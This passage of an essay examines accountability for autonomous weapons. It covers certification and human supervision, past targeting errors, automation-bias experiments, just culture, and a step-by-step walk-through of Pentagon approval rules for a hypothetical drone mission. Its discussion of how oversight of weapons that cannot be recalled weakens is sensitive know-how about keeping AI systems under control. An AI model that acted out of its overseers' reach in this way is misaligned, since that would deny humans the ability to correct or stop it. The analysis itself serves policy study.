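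Cummings's other example is less favourable to certification. In May 1999, an American aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Analysts had used faulty maps, and the reviewers who should have caught the mistake didn't. She says that at least the line of accountability was clear. But about three weeks earlier, in the same air campaign, the F-15E crew over Serbia had avoided hitting a church because their weapon had a camera in its nose. The crew that bombed the embassy had no such picture, so nobody could have noticed the mistake once the reviewers had approved the wrong building.

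Cummings considers a last look through a camera a weak safeguard because the crew has only seconds and may be under fire. She's right that nobody should rely on it, but keeping a second check that sometimes works takes little effort.

A larger difficulty is that certification can't cover failures that testing doesn't reveal. Cummings concedes much of this, writing that engineers don't know how to predict when image-recognition software will misidentify something, and that nobody has worked out how to certify such systems for weapons or driverless cars. She therefore wanted people to stay in control for the time being when targets are moving and the surroundings are confused. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, but a commander can't use a better average score to predict which particular objects, such as an ambulance, the software will misidentify.

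A weapon that makes half as many mistakes as soldiers on average might still attack every vehicle with a particular combination of tarpaulin and mud, across a whole front, until someone stops it. A body certifying that a weapon is better than people would therefore have to look at how its errors cluster as well as how many it makes.

Scharre divides effective control of an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do and the ability to correct it when the prediction fails. Certification helps with prediction and supervision with correction. Certification has to substitute for supervision only when speed or jamming makes supervision impossible. The commander then has only the certification and any limits set before launch, which is a reason to demand much stronger evidence for weapons that nobody can recall.

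### A mistake with every advantage

A ground battle leaves more room for the judgment that people hope a supervisor will supply. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. They had been fighting for twenty hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was following them and getting closer. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

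Ramos concludes that armies shouldn't let machines make such decisions. In his view, software computes probabilities and doesn't judge, while a soldier who sees a child crouching by the road can consider whether the child is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. His account is valuable testimony about what the decision is like, and he has nothing obvious to gain by telling it, but it doesn't measure how well people make such decisions. In the episode he describes, human judgment failed despite good equipment and excellent soldiers, and he accepts that software that compared the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome.

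His three sources may have been less independent than they seemed. Once everyone had learned from the intercepts that the enemy was close, snipers and machine-gunners who saw people moving had a reason to take them for enemies. The Vincennes crew may also have seen what they expected when they reported a descending fighter. Adding more people to a decision doesn't help much if they have all heard the same warning.

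Ramos also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. That seems sensible if the comparison is with a city street. But the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns also involved aircraft in the sky, and the confusion came from broken transponders, missing codes, interference and frightened people.

### When a supervising person helps

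The record suggests that human supervisors sometimes catch the machine's failures, but not reliably. Whether they do depends on several conditions, most of which an army can check before it uses the weapon.

The person needs enough time to notice a problem, understand it and act, and how much time they need depends on what they were doing beforehand. The officer over Serbia was already steering his weapon, but the Patriot crew had to spend part of their minute working out what they were seeing. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, Hawley himself favours a high degree of automation, because people trying to check each missile would be overwhelmed. An army that uses a weapon at such speeds should restrict where and when it operates, and shouldn't count on the operator to catch individual mistakes.

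People also need information from outside the sensors and software that produced the machine's conclusion. A link to headquarters might have saved the Tornado, whereas a second screen showing the Patriot's own classification would not have. After the accident, the commander of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check with a controller after take-off that its identification system was responding, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any failure of the system triggered a cockpit warning. Both changes would let someone discover the fault before a battery had to decide whether to fire.

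Crews need to train on cases where the machine is wrong. Hawley wants them to build trust gradually, by experiencing where the system works and where it doesn't, and to practise on hard cases instead of learning procedures by heart. Since real failures are rare, instructors would have to insert false tracks into exercises much more often than crews would meet them in war. They would also need to include real threats that look doubtful, or crews would learn to hold fire whenever they are unsure. The benefits of this training won't last if the Army moves people to other jobs as soon as they become good at this one, which Hawley says it routinely does.

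The operator must have the authority to act on a doubt, as the officer over Serbia had. Someone more senior may have a wider view of the battle, but consulting them takes time. The Air Force gained that wider view when it reserved every decision to fire a Patriot for itself, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission.

Finally, operators need a way to stop the weapon that works as they expect. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, but that was little use to a crew who believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. The launcher standby was worse, because it prevented firing only until somebody gave the order "ready", which sounded like preparation but caused the launcher to fire. To prevent such problems, Ding proposes involving operators while developers can still change the design. A few hours in a simulator with an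 ordinary crew might have revealed the effect of the "ready" order.

These conditions depend on each other. A crew with enough time and a working abort button will still let the missile fly if all its information indicates that the target is hostile, and a crew that knows the target isn't hostile can't stop the missile without the button. For about twenty years, according to Hawley, American rules required "positive human control" over automated air defences without clearly defining it, and in practice that sometimes meant little more than having someone at the console. That person has a duty to stop a wrong attack but may have no realistic chance of doing so.

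## Does having to answer make people and systems perform better?

Expecting an inquiry might make people more likely to stop a wrong attack, but only when they have a realistic chance of stopping it. If it does, naming someone who must answer for a weapon would make wrongful deaths rarer, as well as give the families of the dead a person to question.

The cycle of accountability that Murphy and Woods described suggests how having to answer could improve performance. An operator who will have to explain a strike has a reason to check her screen against another source. Her commander has a reason to shorten the weapon's search and insist on a radio link that lets someone call it off. An engineer who expects investigators to read her test results has a reason to report a weakness now. These precautions can take time or money, let a target escape, or lead to an argument with a superior, so people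 are more likely to skip them if nobody will ask about them. But fear of questions can also make people worse at their jobs. An officer may refuse a justified attack or stop writing things down.

Nearly all the experiments concern checking, probably because it is the easiest of these precautions to study in a laboratory.

### What the flight simulators showed

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, provides a baseline. In the study, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always right and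 the aid was sometimes wrong, but they still followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six.

They estimated that the aid was about 81 percent reliable, when the true figure was 94 percent, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain their behavior. They also had a joystick to attend to, and checking took effort, so a reason to check might have helped.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students and a simulated flight task. Some students expected to have to justify their performance afterwards, with different groups answering for different aspects of it. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Answering for other things, such as how well they followed the target, didn't have the same effect. An army that judges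 its operators by how fast they work therefore shouldn't expect accountability to make them check more.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that the researcher in such experiments usually acts as an authority figure and stays nearby. Wilkins instead had forty people play a computer game with an automated partner, without an authority figure. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts of resources with the partner and got different scores, but those expecting an interview didn't rate themselves as significantly more prepared to justify their decisions. This is weak evidence, because telling people that nobody is collecting data also gives them less reason to try. Wilkins adds that most experiments on accountability are short, so nobody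 knows how long the effect lasts. This matters for autonomous weapons because an operator may supervise the same one for months.

The results for professional pilots are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. The pilots' own sense of accountability, which the researchers examined afterwards, was associated with better performance. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract from the same research programme, covers two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

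That could simply mean that careful pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments. If so, an army can't make people careful by ordering an inquiry. Or an interview with a psychologist may add little because pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, and would themselves die in a crash. In that case, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if pilots no longer had to answer to anybody, which is closer to the worry about autonomous weapons.

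Making checks easier may help as much as making people answer for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A weapon's designers could display a second sensor's picture next to the first sensor's, so that an operator doesn't have to search for it while a munition is closing on a vehicle.

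### When questions help and when people become defensive

Wider research on accountability better shows which questions improve judgment. Wilkins reviews experiments from the 1980s in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their judgments gave less weight to what they heard first. The same expectation might have helped Ramos's snipers, who had already heard that the enemy was close.

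In 1999 Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner reviewed the research and concluded that accountability works best when people learn about it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed and cares about how they decided rather than the outcome. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and they tend to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves.

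A military inquiry into a mistaken attack doesn't meet several of these conditions. It usually starts because somebody has died, and the officers giving evidence know their superiors' opinions. An army can't easily hide those opinions, but it can tell commanders before a mission which questions it will ask afterwards. It can also put the same questions to a random sample of commanders whose attacks went well. Commanders would then have a reason to take care over every attack, and reviewers would see some careless decisions that happened to turn out fine.

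Defensive behaviour is most likely when only one kind of mistake has consequences. Suppose the hypothetical operator who stops 80 percent of wrong attacks and 10 percent of right ones learns that she will face a court for any wrong attack she lets through, while nobody will ask about the attacks she stops. To use invented figures again, she might start stopping 90 percent of the wrong attacks and 30 percent of the right ones. In a thousand attacks, ten of them wrong, she would then stop one more wrong attack and 198 more right ones. If the right attacks are against missiles heading for a ship, a missile left intact could sink it. An operator who has to answer only for missed threats has the opposite incentive and will fire too readily.

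### From students to soldiers

Experiments with volunteers may overstate how much automation bias affects people who care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias comes from people having no incentive to check. That would support the case for accountability, but experts also know more, so the comparison can't separate motive from knowledge. But even experts are susceptible to the bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of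 experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

Combat differs from these experiments in ways that probably weaken the effect. A student who makes a mistake faces an awkward conversation within the hour, while a soldier at a missile battery may face an inquiry months later but may be dead in a minute if she wrongly holds fire. Accountability also works by making people look at more information and think about it longer, so it can't do much for people who are short of both information and time, as the Patriot crews were.

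The prospect of an inquiry therefore probably matters most to people who have days or months to decide and aren't under fire when they do, such as the testers, the planners and the commander who chooses the search area. But this is an inference from how accountability seems to work. The experiments on automation bias all study the person at the screen, and none measures whether a commander who expects an inquiry sets a shorter time limit or keeps the radio link.

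### Do commanders feel less responsible for unpredictable weapons?

The philosopher Peter Asaro thinks unpredictable weapons weaken commanders' accountability. *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016) quotes him as saying that as weapons become more sophisticated and less predictable, "psychologically commanders feel less responsible for what those systems do". Asaro wants commanders to show that they can fully control a system before they use it in war.

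The article cites no study of commanders. The claim is plausible, because people often have a weaker sense of having caused something when it also depended on chance. But someone who knows that a weapon is unpredictable might instead feel more responsible for launching it, as the owner of a bad-tempered dog might for letting it off the lead.

The closest experiment is in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022). Participants could order mildly painful electric shocks for another volunteer and earned five euro cents for each one. A human carried out some of the orders and a simple robot carried out others. Participants rated how responsible they felt. In the first of two studies, the average rating was 82 percent with the robot and 81 percent with the human. In the second, it was 86 percent with the robot and 76 percent with the human, a significant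 difference. When the experimenter decided and participants only passed on the order, the average was about 56 percent in both studies.

Using a machine didn't make people feel less responsible, and may have made them feel more responsible. Caspar and colleagues had expected something like this because people can share responsibility with another person but less easily with a robot. The result doesn't refute Asaro's claim, because the robot always followed orders. A test of his claim would need a robot that sometimes gave a shock against orders or chose the victim itself. A weapon that chooses its own targets may also seem more like another person a commander can share responsibility with.

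Feeling more responsible also didn't lead participants to order fewer shocks. In the second study, they felt more responsible with the robot than with the human, but ordered an average of 22.6 shocks out of a possible 60 from the robot and 22.5 from the human. Even if Asaro is right about what commanders feel, the effect of those feelings on what they do could be small.

An earlier experiment suggests that responsibility can also be lost between the person who gives an order and the person who obeys it. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, indirectly measured people's sense of agency, the feeling that they caused an event. People who have this feeling tend to judge the interval between their action and the event as shorter. The sense of agency was weaker both in people acting under orders and in those giving them. However, the participants were civilians, who may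 have more autonomy than people in the armed forces, as *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* points out.

### Answerable without the means to act

A sense of responsibility is useful only to someone who can affect the outcome. Safety researchers call it a "responsibility-authority double bind" when a person is answerable for an outcome without the power or information to change it. For example, an operator's display might show only that a munition has classified its target as an armoured vehicle, with twenty seconds to impact. If she lets the attack go ahead and the vehicle is an ambulance, investigators will ask why she didn't stop it. If she stops the attack and the vehicle is a tank that goes on to kill soldiers, they will ask why she overrode a system that had passed its tests. She can't tell which vehicle it is, so the prospect of either inquiry can't improve her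 choice.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which discusses responsibility for civilian harm in human-AI military teams, suggests that some operators in this position will rely too much on the automatic functions, possibly giving up their sense of responsibility, while others will deliberately work around the system to regain some control. The first group will miss the machine's errors, and the second may disable functions that were working. The paper recommends looking for these problems before an army deploys a system, by adding questions about moral responsibility to the interviews that researchers already use to study how experts make decisions.

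If nobody resolves the bind beforehand, the operator may become a moral crumple zone after an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the metaphor from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the person nearest the accident had little control over the technology but absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped water flowing in one of the cooling circuits. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain out. Backup pipes should have supplied more, but someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control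 room showed this. Misleading readings convinced the operators that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made it worse. But the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it. The operators also needed to know the water level, and no instrument showed it directly. Headlines about the operators left out the people who had made these decisions.

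Her case is more convincing about newspapers than about the inquiry. The commission made better design of controls and displays one of its central recommendations, so blaming the operators didn't stop it from finding the deeper problem. The danger is an inquiry that stops once it has found someone who pressed the wrong button, because the next crew will then work in the same badly designed control room.

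Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) calls Air France Flight 447 the clearest example of a moral crumple zone. The pilots stalled the aircraft after ice blocked its speed sensors, and much of the blame fell on them. In 2023 a lower French court cleared Airbus and Air France because it found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both companies of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

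"Solely" is a strong word, because investigators had found that the crew reacted incorrectly. But they also found that the crew lacked thorough training for the problem, and the pilots hadn't designed their own training. The verdict is a weak deterrent because it came seventeen years after the crash and fined each company €225,000, which is less than €1,000 for each of the 228 people who died.

### Punishment and just culture

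Many safety researchers conclude from cases like these that punishment does more harm than good. An organisation can fix only the weaknesses it knows about, and people who expect punishment keep quiet about them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

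Partly in response, NASA set up a confidential reporting system in 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports before passing on what it has learned.

Supporters of punishment have good arguments too. Some people are reckless, and a promise never to blame anyone would protect them. Victims' families may find it insulting to hear that the organisation has learned a lesson. Honest people would probably report some mistakes without immunity, so a large number of reports doesn't prove that immunity has made flying safer. Aviation became much safer over the same decades, but engines, training and collision warnings also improved.

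Aviation's compromise is "just culture", which the European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines as a culture that doesn't punish people for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Unlike in a no-blame system, people can still lose their jobs or go to prison. The difficulty is separating honest mistakes from negligence. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that no line between them exists until somebody draws it, so it matters a great deal who does.

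Just culture is compatible with accountability because people still have to explain a bad outcome, and what happens to them depends on their explanation rather than on the outcome itself. An army could therefore require an explanation from everyone involved after every wrong attack or near miss, but punish only a few of them.

Suppose a munition destroys an ambulance and an inquiry questions four people. The operator saw the ambulance too late because she was dealing with two other munitions. She explains this and keeps her job, and the army gives each operator fewer weapons to supervise. A planner forgot to ask about medical traffic, so he must retrain before approving more missions. A tester knew that mud caused errors in the software but left this out of her report because the project was behind schedule. She loses her post. The commander had heard about the mud from somebody else, yet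 he launched the munition without a time limit over a road civilians use. He faces punishment, and would deserve it even if the munition had hit a tank instead.

Investigators commonly separate such cases with the substitution test. They consider whether another competent person with the same training and information would probably have done the same. If so, punishing this person won't prevent the next mistake. The test clears the operator and faults the commander, but it can mislead if a whole unit has picked up a bad habit. If every tester leaves awkward results out of reports, a substitute would have done so too, and investigators need to question whoever set the schedule.

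Good records make it harder to give a false explanation. Filler argues that AI systems can improve accountability because they can record what information they considered and which options they rejected, often more objectively than a person under stress could remember. But such a record covers only the machine's part of the decision. To show why the commander chose that road or decided against a time limit, the army would also have to make him write down his reasons before the launch, when he doesn't yet know what he will need to defend.

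Just culture is harder to trust in an army than in an airline. Pilots usually die in the crashes they cause, and passengers who lose confidence in an airline can choose another. The people beneath a munition have no such influence over the army that launched it. An army also has reason to hide its weapons' weaknesses from the enemy, and this secrecy makes it easier to describe recklessness as an honest mistake. Someone outside the unit, with access to the secret records and no stake in the weapon's success, should therefore decide whether an explanation is adequate.

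## How does a chain of command assign responsibility?

An outside reviewer must find out who owes an explanation before judging it. Armed forces try to settle this in advance by assigning each decision about a weapon to a particular post. An imaginary American mission shows how far this works. A brigade commander expects enemy armour to counter-attack through an area six kilometres long and three wide. He wants to send twenty single-use attack drones, which will search the area for forty minutes and dive into any armoured vehicle they recognise. The enemy is jamming radios, so the operator will probably lose contact with the drones.

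The main American rule for such a mission is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials call Directive 3000.09. It is an internal policy rather than a law, and revises a 2012 version whose drafting Scharre (2023) led. Its central requirement is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and doesn't require a person to approve each attack or watch it happen. Choosing the area, time limit and kind of target may be enough judgment if senior officials accept it. The 2023 revision added a flow chart and an advisory working group but, as Breaking Defense reported, no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

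The table follows the mission from requirement to report. It combines the directive with ordinary military practice, because the directive doesn't specify every signature.

| Step | Who decides | What they need to know | What they sign or record | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Joint Staff and Army planners | What the drones must attack, and whether they count as autonomous | Statement of the requirement | Planners, by asking for a different weapon |
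| Approval to develop | Under secretaries for policy and for research, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Whether the design leaves room for human judgment and keeps to limits of time and area | Approval | Any of the three |
| Design | The developer's engineers | How the software fails, and what an operator will see when it does | Design and software records | The company, by declining the contract |
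| Testing | Army testers, under the Pentagon's director of operational testing | How the drones perform against an enemy who adapts | Test report | Testers can report a failure but don't decide on fielding |
| Legal review | Army and Pentagon lawyers | How the Army intends to use the drones, and what the tests found | Legal opinion | Lawyers, by finding the weapon unlawful |
| Approval to field | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Whether the tests, training and controls are good enough | Approval | Any of the three |
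| Maintenance | Maintainers and the programme office | What has changed since the tests | Log of repairs and software versions | A maintainer, by grounding a drone |
| Mission order | Brigade commander | Who is in the area, and what the drones get wrong | Order setting area, time and targets | The commander or a superior |
| Launch | Operator | Whether the settings match the order, and whether the situation has changed | Launch record | The operator, if the order is clearly unlawful; otherwise she can raise a concern |
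| Report | Commander, then investigators | What the drones attacked, and why | Report, with logs | Nobody should be able to |

### Does the mission need senior approval?

The planners have to decide whether the drones count as autonomous, because only autonomous weapons need approval from the top of the Pentagon. That depends on the plan as well as the drone. The Department of Defense treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its targets. Those targets can be a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as any tank of a certain model. If scouts have found the enemy tanks and the commander sends the drones after them, he can argue that he selected the targets. If he sends the same drones to attack any armour they find, the attack is autonomous.

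An army in a hurry could therefore buy drones for semi-autonomous use, skip the senior review, and later let a commander use them to search a wide area. On paper, the directive prevents this by requiring the combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in each part of the world, to ensure that nobody uses a weapon in this way without approval.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. They include weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and an operator supervises them. The Phalanx fits this description. The twenty drones don't, because they search for enemies and the operator may not be able to supervise them. Pentagon officials who decide that a weapon is exempt are supposed to document the decision, so investigators can later see why there was no senior review.

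### Approval and testing

Three officials must approve the drones before full development begins. Among other things, they check that the drones will complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intends. A drone that can't do so must break off or request further instructions from the operator. Jamming may block that request, so these drones need a way to stop by themselves, such as a timer that crashes them into empty ground after forty minutes. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The officials would have to decide whether a timer is enough.

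The directive binds the department's own organisations, so its requirements reach the developer's engineers through the contract. It requires the controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. That would have helped the Patriot crew whose launcher fired when an officer ordered it to "ready". A newer Pentagon instruction covers engineers who write software with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the developers stay fully accountable for the code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. The developers must also record which models they used, so they can't blame an unnamed coding assistant in an inquiry.

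Testers must give the approving officials "sufficient confidence" that the drones will work as expected, but the directive sets no figure for this. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

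Suppose the testers show the drones 300 vehicles that the drones should leave alone, and they attack none of them. The testers can then conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the drones wrongly attack fewer than about one such vehicle in a hundred. If ten such vehicles are in the search area, the chance of at least one wrong attack could still be almost 10 percent, and it could be higher if the area looks different from the test range. Officials would get the wrong impression from a test report that contained only the result "no failures in 300 trials".

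After the legal review, three officials must approve the drones a second time before the Army can field them. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the officials now check test results and training instead of plans. They also check that engineers can reprogram the drones quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Because all three must approve the weapon, none can say that a majority overruled them. This avoids the problem with Pettit's committee, which approved a munition that every member thought it should reject.

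The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Outsiders can't easily tell how demanding the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, nobody outside the Pentagon knew of a weapon that had gone through one, and that in 2023 an official wouldn't comment on individual systems. The reviews may have discouraged the services from submitting weak proposals, or the services may have found ways to avoid the reviews.

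The right to refuse is also less useful if refusing is difficult. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials who reject a request must now give a signed explanation, and that lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. The memo doesn't cover attack drones like the brigade's. There is a good argument for the memo, because soldiers can die while a base waits for a working defence. But officials have a reason to approve doubtful weapons if approvals require less explanation than rejections.

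### Is it still the weapon they approved?

Months after the final approval, a maintainer loads new software onto the drones. The new version may recognise tanks under a camouflage net that the enemy started using last week, but it may also be worse at recognising ambulances.

The Department of Defense requires further tests after such changes, to check that critical safety features still work. The drones need a new senior review if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those that the officials approved. The directive's working group can advise on whether a weapon needs a review, but only when a service or another part of the department asks, and the people who ask are often those a new review would delay.

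In a January 2026 AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, Hegseth called for the military to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted updates to reach operators faster than the enemy can adapt. An army whose drones can't recognise the enemy's new camouflage will lose people, so fast updates can also make soldiers safer. But 30 days leaves little time for realistic tests, and a weapon that changes every month may need someone to decide every month whether its approval still applies.

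The maintainer should at least ground any drone whose camera fails its checks and record which software version each drone runs. If a drone attacks an ambulance, investigators can then test the same version on similar images. Without the record, they might test a later version that no longer has the fault.

### The commander's order

The commander decides whether this mission is a good use of the drones. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates them to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Combatant commanders must ensure that their forces use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and training. The brigade commander therefore needs to know what the testers found. If they tested the drones in open country and his area includes a village, he is relying on evidence from different terrain.

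Rules of engagement are orders from higher headquarters that specify when troops may use force, against whom, and within what limits. They can be stricter than the law, for example by forbidding attacks within 500 metres of a hospital or requiring a senior officer's permission for attacks in a town. A human pilot can apply a rule that depends on judgment, such as whether someone shows hostile intent. Twenty drones that recognise shapes can't, so the commander's staff must translate the rules into settings, such as a map of forbidden zones and a list of targets. If they can't translate a rule, the commander has reason to shrink the area or send a different weapon.

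A weapons control status is a brief order, most familiar from air defence, that tells crews how to treat a target nobody has clearly identified. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Crews may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

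This is hard to apply to drones because their software gives a confidence score instead of making a positive identification. The staff could translate "tight" as an instruction to attack only when the score for an armoured vehicle is above 95 percent. This would rule out many doubtful targets, but the muddy ambulance might have scored 97. "Free" would be worse, since the drones might attack a tractor for not looking like a friendly tank.

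Headquarters can also change the status by radio. If friendly infantry breaks through, for example, headquarters can order "hold", and crews who hear the order will stop firing. Drones that have lost contact keep their launch settings, so the commander has to choose settings that will be right for the full forty minutes, or shorten the mission.

The time limit also affects how much the commander needs to know about the surroundings. An ambulance travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly 27 kilometres in forty minutes, so one that is far from the area at launch may reach it before the drones stop. With a limit of fifteen minutes, it could come from at most ten kilometres away, and intelligence officers have far fewer roads to check. A commander who chooses the longer limit should be able to explain why he needed it.

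The US military's revised targeting manual of April 2026 makes commanders responsible for following the law of war and for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks, whichever automated tools they use, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV. The manual isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't published it, so the families of an ambulance crew hit in an attack couldn't read the rule that makes the commander responsible.

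The software that advises the commander may matter as much as the software on the drones. Suppose a program at headquarters combined sensor reports and recommended this area. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, should itself count as a weapon system. The directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so officials could review the drones thoroughly without examining the program that recommended sending them to a busy road. Counting every planning tool as a weapon would overwhelm the reviewers, but a program that picks the place and the target has a large part in the attack. Experts cited by NDTV want automated checks against public maps to flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might find a clinic in the search area, though it wouldn't find a moving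 ambulance.

### Launch and report

The operator enters the area, the time limit and the target types, and checks them against the order. Her service must have certified that she knows what the drones can do and what they get wrong. If she sees refugees on the road, she should tell the commander before she launches. She must refuse a clearly unlawful order, but most bad orders are merely risky, and a junior operator can do little about those except object. Once the enemy jams the link, she shouldn't have to answer for attacks she could neither see nor stop, though she can still answer for the settings she entered.

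Afterwards, the unit counts the wrecks and reports what the drones hit. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) warns that accountability for a breach of the law of war would be "elusive if not impossible" without rules requiring audit trails, though it concedes that audit trails make systems more expensive.

The directive requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't require a drone to save its last pictures. A single-use drone destroys its own memory when it attacks, and jamming may prevent it from sending anything first. The Army could have one drone in the group record the others and fly home, though the group would then attack with one fewer warhead. Without that recording, investigators will have the order, the settings and the software version, but they may never learn what the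 attacking drone's camera captured.

### Has the Pentagon dropped the human-judgment rule?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that Hegseth's January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment, the rule behind this procedure. The memo's public text doesn't remove the requirement, and it mentions neither the directive nor human judgment. The memo also has a classified annex, which could contain more. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and NDTV's report later that month still described the requirement as current policy, so the claim is probably wrong.

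Human Rights Watch has reason to worry. In the memo, the Department of War accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers". The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The human-judgment rule isn't set by statute, but the directive lets the deputy secretary waive only the senior reviews, not the rule. The memo leaves unclear whether the new board can waive the rule too. The under secretary for research has conflicting roles, as head of the board and as one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

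Trump's order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to issue the update, and requires a review every year after that. The 2023 text is therefore a safe guide only up to that deadline. The order calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. A strict version of that requirement would be hard to meet with twenty drones that nobody can contact. The order also makes commanders accountable, but the obligations it lists in that passage concern censorship, surveillance and civil liberties, not wrongful attacks.

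The revised targeting manual points towards less human control. According to NDTV, it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and warns that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying on AI without human oversight. When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The official's assurance goes further than the directive requires, but a statement to the press isn't an order, and no commander would face discipline for departing from it.

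### A command for autonomous weapons

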